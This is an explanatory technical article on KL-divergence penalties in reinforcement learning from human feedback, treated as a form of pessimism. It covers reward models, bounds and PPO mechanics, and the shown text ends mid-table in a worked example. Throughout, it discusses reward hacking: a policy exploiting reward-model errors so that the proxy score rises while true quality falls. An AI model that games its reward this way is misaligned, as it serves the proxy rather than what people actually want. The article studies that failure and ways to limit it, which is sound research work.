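# KL regularisation as a form of pessimism in reinforcement learning from human feedback

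## Reward models, KL divergence and pessimism

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. The predictions are wrong in places, and a language model that trains on them for long enough ends up exploiting the mistakes. The usual safeguard is a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the language model has moved from a fixed earlier version of itself. Several researchers interpret this penalty as a form of pessimism. In reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, pessimism means assuming that an option is worse than it looks when there is little data about it.

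### From comparisons to a trained policy

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shows all three in detail in an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts.

They began with supervised fine-tuning, training pretrained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. In reinforcement learning, the thing being trained is called a policy. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the reference policy, which is used in later steps to measure how far the trained policy has moved.

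Next came the reward model. Paid labellers looked at two summaries of the same post and picked the better one, and the team released about 65,000 such comparisons. The reward model is a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. What connects that number to the labellers' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

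$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A gap of 1 in reward means that people prefer the higher-scoring response about 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula depends only on reward gaps, so adding ten points to every response changes no prediction. The zero of the scale is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

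The last step is policy optimisation. The policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable. Labellers preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written summaries 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. It is difficult to decide how far to optimise the policy, because it trains on the reward model's score (the proxy reward), while people want the quality that the score should measure (the true reward).

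### Why a fitted reward model overrates some responses

Some of the gap between proxy and true reward comes from lack of data. A reward model is trained on a modest number of comparisons from a narrow range of responses, but must score whatever the policy produces. More labels help slowly. In the summarisation project, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 per cent. The labels are also noisy, since labellers agreed with the researchers only 77 per cent of the time.

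Other errors are systematic. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries by making small edits. When the edits also shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time. The model favoured longer summaries more strongly than did the people it was trained to imitate.

Even unbiased errors would cause trouble, because optimisation selects for overestimates. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give an example with 1,000 actions, each of which yields a reward of either 0 or 1. The first yields 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset holds 10,000 trials of it. Each of the others yields 1 with probability 0.01, and the dataset holds a single trial of each. About ten of these bad actions will have yielded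 1 on their only trial, so their average will be 1, while the good action's average will almost certainly be slightly below 1. Choosing the action with the highest average therefore selects a bad action nearly every time, even though the data make the right choice clear. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse.

Buckman and colleagues also prove a general bound that shows where the damage comes from. Write $V(\pi)$ for the true value of a policy and $\hat V(\pi)$ for its estimated value, $\pi^*$ for the policy that is truly best and $\hat\pi$ for the one that looks best. Then

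$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\Big([V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)]+[V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)]\Big)+\max_{\pi}\big(\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)\big)$$

The first term on the right is small as long as there is one good policy whose value the estimate does not badly understate. The second is small only if the estimate does not greatly overstate the value of any policy. Underestimates therefore do limited harm, but a single large overestimate can lead to a bad choice of policy. For a language model, that overestimate could occur on any text the model could write.

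In RLHF this result is called overoptimisation, or reward hacking, and it occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw it when they trained a series of policies with progressively weaker penalties. The summaries got better and then worse, and with the weakest penalties the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Lambert thinks RLHF can never fully solve the problem, because a learned reward is at best a proxy for the true reward.

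### KL divergence and the penalised objective

The KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an average, taken over the policy's own responses, of the log of a probability ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. Training moves the policy to 0.5 for each. The log-ratio is then ln(0.5/0.99) = −0.68 for A and ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.91 for B. Since the trained policy gives each response half the time, the KL divergence is the simple average of the two, 1.61 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

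The order of the two distributions matters in this formula. Averaging over the reference policy's responses instead would give 0.64 nats for the same pair. RLHF uses the first version, which the literature calls the reverse KL. It penalises a policy heavily for putting probability where the reference policy has little, but barely penalises it for dropping a rare response. A policy that always answers B has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.61 nats, while one that always answers A, and so has dropped B, has a divergence of 0.01 nats.

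The quantity that RLHF maximises is the average proxy reward $\hat r$ minus a multiple of this divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL penalty, whose weight β sets the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, moving one nat further away increases the objective only if it adds more than 0.1 to the proxy reward.

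The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used it to fine-tune networks that generated melodies and molecules. Their reward for melodies was an incomplete set of rules from music theory, and staying near a network trained on real melodies preserved what the rules left out. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the same kind of penalty to chatbots that learned from a fixed set of human conversations. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to GPT-2, with a reward model r trained on human comparisons. They wanted the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and coherent, and to stop the policy "from moving too far from the range where r is valid". Stiennon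 and colleagues kept the term for much the same reasons. According to Lambert, it is still the most popular regulariser in 2026 and most RLHF implementations use it, while many alternatives have lasted only one generation of models.

Ziegler's remark about validity assumes that the reference policy matches the data distribution, meaning the distribution of the responses that labellers compared. A reward model is reliable, if anywhere, on the data distribution, whereas the penalty measures distance from the reference policy. The two coincide in the runs where Ziegler and colleagues collected all their labels in advance, because every response that labellers saw came from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from several sources, including the original human authors and partly trained policies, so in their work the reference policy only approximates the data distribution.

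### Pessimism and fixed datasets

Offline reinforcement learning studies agents that must learn from a fixed dataset, without trying actions out. An ordinary agent can recover from optimism, because if it overrates an action, it takes the action, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate. Jaques and colleagues point out in their chatbot paper that an agent with a fixed dataset also favours uncertain actions but cannot discover that it was wrong.

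The remedy is to judge each option by a low estimate of its value that is still consistent with the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as subtracting a penalty from the estimated value of an action in a given situation and optimising the result. The penalty is large where the data cover that action poorly. In the 1,000-action problem, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives a lower limit of about 0.975 at 99 per cent confidence for the action with 10,000 trials. For an action with one lucky trial, the limit falls below zero, which is uninformative. An agent that ranks actions by their lower limits therefore picks the right one.

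The discount has to differ between options to do any good. Buckman and colleagues note that subtracting the same large constant from every estimate makes an agent gloomier and leaves its choice exactly as it was. (In RLHF such a constant would be doubly idle, since the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the gaps between rewards.)

RLHF with a fixed set of comparisons is an offline problem in this sense, even though PPO generates new responses throughout training. The frozen reward model scores every response, and no person checks the ones it overrates. Collecting new labels during training changes this. When Ziegler and colleagues did so, labellers preferred the resulting Reddit summaries 71 per cent of the time to those from a policy trained only on labels collected at the start. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a cheerful style, the extra labels made no clear difference.

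Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, made the connection to offline learning precise. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response, and that the reward model learns the weights from $n$ comparisons. The fitted weights converge to the true ones when the error is measured only along the directions the data explore. But for any number of comparisons, there are problems in which the policy that simply maximises the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. If the data cover the responses of a good policy, a policy that maximises a pessimistic estimate of the reward has a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Real reward models are not linear in known features, so the theorem is only a guide to their behaviour.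 Zhu and colleagues suggest that the regularisation in InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is one way to supply the pessimism needed.

A KL penalty is a form of pessimism, but a blunt one. Buckman and colleagues separate two kinds of pessimistic algorithm. Uncertainty-aware algorithms estimate the uncertainty in each action's value and discount the value accordingly. Proximal algorithms, which include the KL-penalised chatbots, penalise any departure from the policy that produced the data. Buckman and colleagues show that an uncertainty-aware penalty reduces to a proximal one when the uncertainty estimate is the crudest possible, a constant ceiling for every action. Because the proximal penalty never relaxes, a proximal algorithm may not find the best policy even with unlimited data. They supported the uncertainty-aware kind with mathematical arguments and experiments on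 a small grid world, and in 2020 they expected better uncertainty estimates for neural networks to make proximal algorithms obsolete. Six years later, most RLHF still uses the KL penalty.

A blunt discount can be too small to stop overoptimisation (under-correction) or so large that it rules out good policies (over-correction). The two responses from before, A and B, have reference probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. If their proxy rewards are 0 and 1, the policy that maximises the penalised objective answers B 99.6 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and about 7 per cent of the time at β = 0.5. If B deserves its score, the larger β is an over-correction that loses most of a real improvement. If people would find B much worse than A, the smaller β is an under-correction, because the policy almost always gives the bad answer.

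Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that current methods are not pessimistic enough about some policies and too pessimistic about others. To see how this could happen, suppose a third response, C, is as rare as B under the reference policy and has the same proxy reward, but that reward is accurate for B and too high for C. The KL penalty depends only on probabilities, so it is the same for both, and no choice of β will let the policy move to B while keeping it away from C.

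## The argument that KL divergence measures uncertainty

The KL penalty depends only on probabilities, so it takes an argument to connect it with the reward model's mistakes. Xu and colleagues give that argument as an intuition before criticising the methods that rely on it. The KL divergence between a policy's responses and the dataset, they write, "can indicate the degree of uncertainty in evaluating the policy", and a more uncertain policy calls for more pessimism. The full reasoning has four steps:

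1. The reward model is accurate on responses like those in its training data.
2. Its errors can grow as the policy moves away from those responses.
3. KL divergence from the reference policy measures how far the policy has moved.
4. Subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the proxy reward therefore gives a cautious estimate of the true reward.

Most accounts do not separate these steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes directly from the danger that a policy will exploit reward-model errors to the penalty meant to prevent it. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) makes the stronger claim that staying near the starting policy "ensures" that the reward model scores only responses like those it was trained on.

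In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) distinguish the underlying problem from ordinary overfitting. If a dataset omits some kinds of response, nobody can learn from it how people would judge them, however well the reward model fits the judgements it contains. It is less clear whether KL divergence supplies the right amount of caution about those responses.

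### A lower bound on the true reward

Part of the intuition can be turned into a theorem. The tool is the entropy inequality, also known as the Donsker–Varadhan inequality after the two mathematicians who developed it. For any function $g$ of the prompt and response,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{g}\big]$$

where the averages run over prompts as well as responses. The left side is the average of $g$ under the trained policy, and the last term depends only on the reference policy.

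*TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, includes the proof, which is short. Let $\pi_g$ be the distribution obtained by multiplying the reference probability of each response by $e^{g}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_g$ is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^g]$. A KL divergence is never negative, so rearranging gives the inequality.

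Now let $g$ be the reward model's overestimate, $\hat r - r$, divided by the penalty weight β. Multiplying through by β gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r-r]\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{(\hat r-r)/\beta}\big]$$

and moving the terms around gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\;\ge\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)-C_\beta,\qquad C_\beta=\beta\ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{(\hat r-r)/\beta}\big]$$

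The expression in the large bracket is the objective that RLHF maximises. The constant $C_\beta$ involves only the reference policy's responses, so it is the same for every policy that training might produce. Maximising the penalised proxy reward therefore maximises a lower bound on the true reward, as pessimism requires. The theorem also removes the need to assume the second premise. If the errors are modest on the reference policy's responses, the inequality limits how large their average can become for a policy at a given distance from the reference policy.

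To put numbers on this, suppose that the errors on the reference policy's responses average zero and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The constant is then σ²/(2β), and the average overestimate is at most

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

A larger β raises the first term and lowers the second. The bound is smallest when the two terms are equal, at β = σ/√(2·KL), where its value is σ√(2·KL). With σ = 1, this minimum is 2 at a divergence of 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats, so quadrupling the divergence doubles the bound on the overestimate.

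| KL (nats) | β | β × KL | Constant σ²/(2β) | Bound on the overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 (best) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.25 (best) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 0.05 (best) | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If the errors are normally distributed, the bound σ√(2·KL) is reached exactly by the policy that raises the probability of responses based only on how much the reward model overrates them. The reward model overrates this policy's responses by an average of 2σ at a KL divergence of 2 nats, and 4σ at 8 nats.

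The same inequality also limits how much training can raise the reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if the rewards of the reference policy's responses have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, no training algorithm can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2·KL), where σ now describes the spread of rewards. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives this limit for the true reward. The most a policy can gain and the most it can be overrated therefore grow at the same rate, and we cannot tell one from the other by KL divergence alone.

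### How little a weak penalty guarantees

The last three rows of the table use β = 0.05 because it is a common setting. The summarisation experiments in *REBEL* (2024) used it for PPO and several other algorithms, and open-instruct, a public training codebase, fixes β at this value, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. With σ = 1, the constant is then 10, which is much larger than the KL term at any ordinary distance. A β of 0.05 would be the best choice only for a policy with a KL of about 200 nats, roughly where PPO ended up in Xu and colleagues' experiments when it ran without a penalty.

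How bad this is depends on the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference policy's responses had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, σ = 1 would mean a very poor reward model, because errors alone could account for all the variation in its scores. With σ = 0.5 the constant falls to 2.5, but the average proxy reward would still have to rise by 2.5 standard deviations, plus the KL term, before the bound guaranteed any improvement over the reference policy.

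The size of the constant does not affect which policy maximises the objective, because every policy shares it. It affects only the guarantee that can be proved for that policy. But a loose proof does not explain the whole gap. Suppose that every response has a true reward of 0, and that the reward model scores them all correctly except one, which it scores at 10. Suppose also that the reference policy produces this response once in a million times. A policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the reference policy. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.69 and the proxy reward is 10. The penalty would outweigh the reward only if β were above about 0.72.

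### Is the reward model reliable near the reference policy?

The theorem holds for any reward model, but it is useful only if the errors on the reference policy's responses are small, and they may not be. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible responses. The most common one has a reference probability of 0.5 and a true reward of 0, but its proxy reward is 0.9, the highest of the five. The reference policy earns an average true reward of 0.31. The policy that maximises the penalised objective at β = 0.05 gives the overrated response 89 per cent of the time and earns an average of only 0.09, although its KL divergence from the reference policy is less than half a nat. Most of the damage comes from an error that existed before training, on a response that the reference policy already favoured.

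The argument also relies on the reference policy to stand in for the data distribution. Huang and colleagues assume that all the labelled responses were sampled from the reference policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that this is often false. For example, the UltraFeedback dataset contains comparisons between responses from a pool of language models that included GPT-4. Developers who use it to train a smaller model don't have the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its responses, so they cannot measure how far their policy is from the data. They measure its distance from their own fine-tuned model instead.

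The entropy inequality still holds after this substitution, since it holds for any reference policy, but σ now describes the reward model's errors on the small model's own responses. Labellers may never have seen these responses, so a reward model that does well on UltraFeedback could still have a large σ. The penalty can also increase as uncertainty falls. If the small model learns to write more like GPT-4, it moves away from the reference policy and towards the labelled responses, where the reward model has had the most training.

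*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model between rounds of PPO. In each round, the method measures KL divergence from the previous round's policy rather than from the original fine-tuned model. This weakens the penalty overall, because the policy can move further each round without being penalised for its movement in earlier rounds. Measuring from the previous round's policy makes sense if the penalty is meant to mark where the reward model is reliable, since retraining should move that region too.

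### What the divergence leaves out

The penalty stays the same as data accumulate, so a team with 100,000 comparisons applies the same penalty per nat as a team with 1,000, although it has much better reason to trust its scores. The derivation shows how to adjust the penalty. The best β is proportional to σ, so if the reward model's errors are half as large, the penalty should be half as large too. (Aouad and colleagues study the KL budget instead, and prove that the budget worth using grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.) But σ is defined by comparing the proxy reward with a true reward that nobody observes. An ordinary reward model doesn't help, because it outputs a single score with no estimate of uncertainty, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

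The penalty also doesn't depend on which responses the reward model misjudges, as the example of responses B and C showed. Barla and colleagues imagine two responses with almost equal estimated rewards. The slightly higher estimate is far less certain, so the other response is the sensible choice. They say that RLHF would choose the risky one and conclude that it lacks pessimism. This slightly overstates the problem, because the KL penalty would make the policy mix the two responses in proportions that depend partly on the reference policy. If the reference policy gave them equal probability, the trained policy would favour the risky one only slightly. But their main point stands, because the mixture doesn't depend on how uncertain each estimate is.

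It is also easy to mistake a limit on the error for a measurement of it. Wahi calls such a limit an "upper envelope" and shows with another small example how far the error can fall below it. There are three responses, all with a true reward of 0, and the reward model wrongly gives the second a score of 1. The reference policy chooses each a third of the time, so its average overestimate is 0.33. Compare two policies:

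- One gives the three responses probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. It is 0.280 nats from the reference policy, and its overestimate is 0.15.
- The other gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. It is 0.013 nats away, and its overestimate is 0.40.

The policy that moved about twenty times as far is less overrated than the other because it moved away from the mistake. Xu and colleagues report a similar mismatch in trained language models, where a policy with a very high KL divergence performed well.

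So it is safe to assume that errors can grow with distance, but whether they do is an empirical question. To explain why the true reward can fall behind as the proxy reward rises, Mroueh has to assume separately that the proxy overestimates the true reward by an amount that increases with KL divergence. The entropy inequality does not imply this, so Mroueh cites experiments to support it.

The last weak point is that the constant $C_\beta$ can be infinite. It contains the average of $e^{(\hat r-r)/\beta}$, and dividing by a small β before taking the exponential gives enormous weight to rare, large overestimates. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) states that the underlying formula holds only if this kind of average is finite. It always is when the errors are normally distributed. If the chance of an overestimate larger than $t$ shrinks only as fast as $e^{-t/s}$,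 the average is finite only when β is greater than $s$, so a penalty weight of 0.05 guarantees nothing for errors with $s$ = 0.1. If the tail is heavier than exponential, no β gives a guarantee.

Mroueh works out an intermediate case, sub-gamma tails, in which the limit becomes σ√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c is a constant describing the tail. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the limit at 8 nats is 8, twice the value for normal errors.

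One way round the problem is to assume that the errors are bounded. Wahi uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if all the errors lie in an interval of width M, the average overestimate can differ from the reference policy's by at most M√(KL/2). This bound needs no assumption about tails, but it can quickly become useless as the KL divergence grows. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, no overestimate can exceed 1, but M can be as large as 2. For a reference policy whose errors average zero, the bound then reaches 1 at half a nat. Mroueh adds that most reward models are not bounded, because their final layer can output any number.

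These gaps help to explain how the theorem can hold even though Huang and colleagues call KL regularisation "insufficient to induce pessimism". They treat it as a way of quantifying uncertainty, but they require an algorithm to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and a valid lower bound can be far too loose to achieve that.

### Fluency, and the reference policy as a prior

Pessimism is only one explanation for the penalty. The researchers who introduced it to RLHF also wanted varied and coherent output, and Stiennon and colleagues add that it encourages the policy to explore. Ziegler and colleagues treated the penalty as part of the definition of some tasks. They asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation, such as how cheerful it was, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

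Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show why the concern for variety does not depend on errors in the reward model. Without a penalty, the best policy is to give the single highest-scoring response every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse and argue that a language model should avoid it even when that response really is the best. They concede that a user may want only the best output for a task such as summarisation, but they think a full distribution is still worth keeping, partly because it lets developers measure the model's confidence.

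Their own explanation is Bayesian. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, the exponential of the reward as the evidence and the trained policy as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that KL-regularised reward maximisation and Bayesian inference have the same solution. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, response B's one-point lead in reward over A multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, so its probability rises from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent. β sets how much a point of reward counts as evidence, so a strong penalty means a small update, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes.

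For an ordinary reward model, all three explanations lead to the same formula and the same trained policy, but they differ in how they treat uncertainty about the reward. Hahami and colleagues consider a reward model that outputs a normal distribution for each response, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (This σ is the uncertainty about one response, whereas the σ in the earlier bound was the spread of errors across many.) Under the Bayesian reading, averaging the evidence over the possible rewards gives an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β). Uncertainty raises the score because the exponential gives most weight to the chance that the response is excellent. If training instead has to guard against an adversary who can shift the distribution but is penalised for doing so, the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2β). With μ = 2, σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the same response has an effective reward of 3 under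 the Bayesian reading and 1 under the adversarial one.

Hahami and colleagues use a single β to control both how far the policy may move from the reference policy and how cautious it should be about uncertain rewards. They say this is only for simplicity; the two weights need not be equal.

The explanations also differ on how β should change as the reward model improves. On the pessimistic reading, β should fall as σ falls and reach zero for a perfect reward model. If the penalty is there for fluency and variety, a perfect reward model is no reason to drop it. The Bayesian reading is less definite, and Korbak and colleagues admit that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β. They also could not use it to explain why average reward in RLHF runs rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The entropy inequality partly explains this pattern, since no policy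 can gain more than σ√(2·KL) when rewards are light-tailed.

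## How the penalty works in PPO

PPO cannot compute the KL divergence exactly because there are too many possible responses to sum over. Instead, it estimates the divergence from the responses the policy generates during training, and subtracts the estimate from the reward one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### One training step

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert counts four models in a PPO run: the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference policy and a value model, which predicts how much reward the rest of a response will earn. A training step uses all four:

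1. The policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. The reward model reads the whole response and gives it a single score.
3. The reference policy computes the probability that it would have given each token of that response. The log of the policy's probability divided by the reference probability is the token's log-ratio.
4. Each token receives a reward of minus β times its log-ratio. The last token also receives the reward model's score.
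5. PPO compares these rewards with the value model's predictions. It makes tokens that did better than predicted more probable, and tokens that did worse less probable.

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, write the result of step 4 as a list of rewards, one per token. For example, with β = 0.1, a three-token response with log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7 and a score of 1.2 gets rewards of −0.05, +0.02 and 1.13, which add up to 1.10. The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, here 1.0, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The total reward is therefore the score minus β times the response's log-ratio, as the penalised objective requires.

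### Why a sampled log-ratio can be negative

The second token in this example earned a small bonus because the policy now gives it a lower probability than the reference policy does, which makes its log-ratio negative. Individual log-ratios can be negative even though their average, the KL divergence, cannot. In the earlier example, where training moved responses A and B to 0.5 each, the log-ratio is −0.68 for A and 3.91 for B, and the KL divergence is their average, 1.61. The bonus for A pushes its probability back up.

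Some code replaces the negative values with zero, including the public codebase AlpacaFarm, which Sun and colleagues modified. This makes the estimate less noisy but biases it upwards. In the A and B example, the average rises from 1.61 to 1.96.

Another estimator is $\rho-1-\ln\rho$, where $\rho$ is the reference probability divided by the policy's probability. It is never negative and still has the right average. For A and B it gives 0.30 and 2.93, which again average 1.61. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later algorithm that replaces the value model with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt, usually uses this estimator. GRPO adds it directly to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) rather than including it in the reward.

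Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the choice of KL estimator and its placement in the reward or the loss together determine what the policy learns. Putting the plain log-ratio in the reward, as PPO does, gives the correct gradient on average when the policy trains on its own fresh responses. Putting it in the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise but no effective penalty. GRPO's usual combination of estimator and placement gives, at each token, the gradient of the forward KL, which averages over the reference policy's choices.

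The direction of the KL matters for pessimism because the lower bound on true reward in the previous section relies on the reverse KL. The forward and reverse versions also differ on rare tokens. When training has raised a token's probability to 0.5, the forward version pushes it back down about equally hard whether the reference probability was one in a hundred or one in a million. The reverse version's push grows with the log-ratio, which is 3.9 in the first case and 13.1 in the second.

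Shah and colleagues tested the combinations on maths problems. PPO's version and GRPO's usual version both trained stably, and PPO's gave better results. Putting GRPO's estimator in the reward caused at least partial collapse in training at every β they tried. A program checked the answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. The experiment is therefore evidence more about stability than about overoptimisation.

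### Fixed and adaptive β

The simplest way to set β is to choose a number and keep it. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They found, however, that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some tasks they therefore chose a target divergence, $T$, and let β adjust according to the current divergence, $K$:

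$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta_{\text{old}}\,\Big(1+0.1\;\mathrm{clip}\big(K/T-1,\;-0.2,\;0.2\big)\Big)$$

The clip function limits values to between −0.2 and 0.2, so β changes by at most 2 per cent per update. With a target of 6 nats, the value used for descriptive writing, a policy at 9 nats is 50 per cent over. The function reduces this to 20 per cent, so β rises by 2 per cent. If the policy stays that far over the target, β doubles in about 35 updates.

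An adaptive β keeps the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy near a chosen target. Doubling every reward would eventually double β and leave the policy where it was, so the scale of the rewards no longer matters. But the adjustment doesn't take the reward model's accuracy into account. β rises just as much when the policy moves away from the reference policy by exploiting the reward model's errors as when it does so by making a real improvement.

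### PPO's own limit on each update

PPO also restrains the policy by clipping, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. For each token, PPO divides the current policy's probability by that of the policy that generated the response slightly earlier in training. Once this ratio leaves a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the rewards favour, moving it further no longer improves PPO's objective.

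This clipping keeps single updates small and training stable, but it does not tie the policy to a fixed point, because the band moves with the policy after each batch of responses. A token whose probability rises by 20 per cent per batch goes from 0.01 to 0.38 in 20 batches. Sun and colleagues give this as the reason for the KL penalty, since a clipped policy can still end up exploiting the reward model after enough small steps. Some descriptions call PPO's clipped objective a pessimistic bound, but it is pessimistic about the size of a step and does not account for errors in the reward.

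### The policy that training aims for

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the task is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that add up to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\hat r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

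$$\hat r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta+\lambda=0$$

Since −β + λ is the same for every response, the rest of the left-hand side must be too. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the formula that Korbak and colleagues read as Bayes' rule, now with its normalising constant:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

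At this optimum, every response that the reference policy can give has the same reward after the penalty, β ln Z. A higher proxy reward is exactly offset by a higher log-ratio, so no further change to the policy would improve PPO's objective. A response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its proxy reward.

PPO only approximates this solution. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a task with a known reward and found that their policies fell clearly short of it after two million training samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

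Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2))/\beta}$$

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, uses this ratio to explain two failures. First, when the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the worse one becomes more common if its proxy reward is higher. Second, a good response that is rare relative to another under the reference policy stays just as rare relative to it if their proxy rewards are equal.

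### A worked example with three responses

Suppose the reference policy can answer a prompt in three ways:

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
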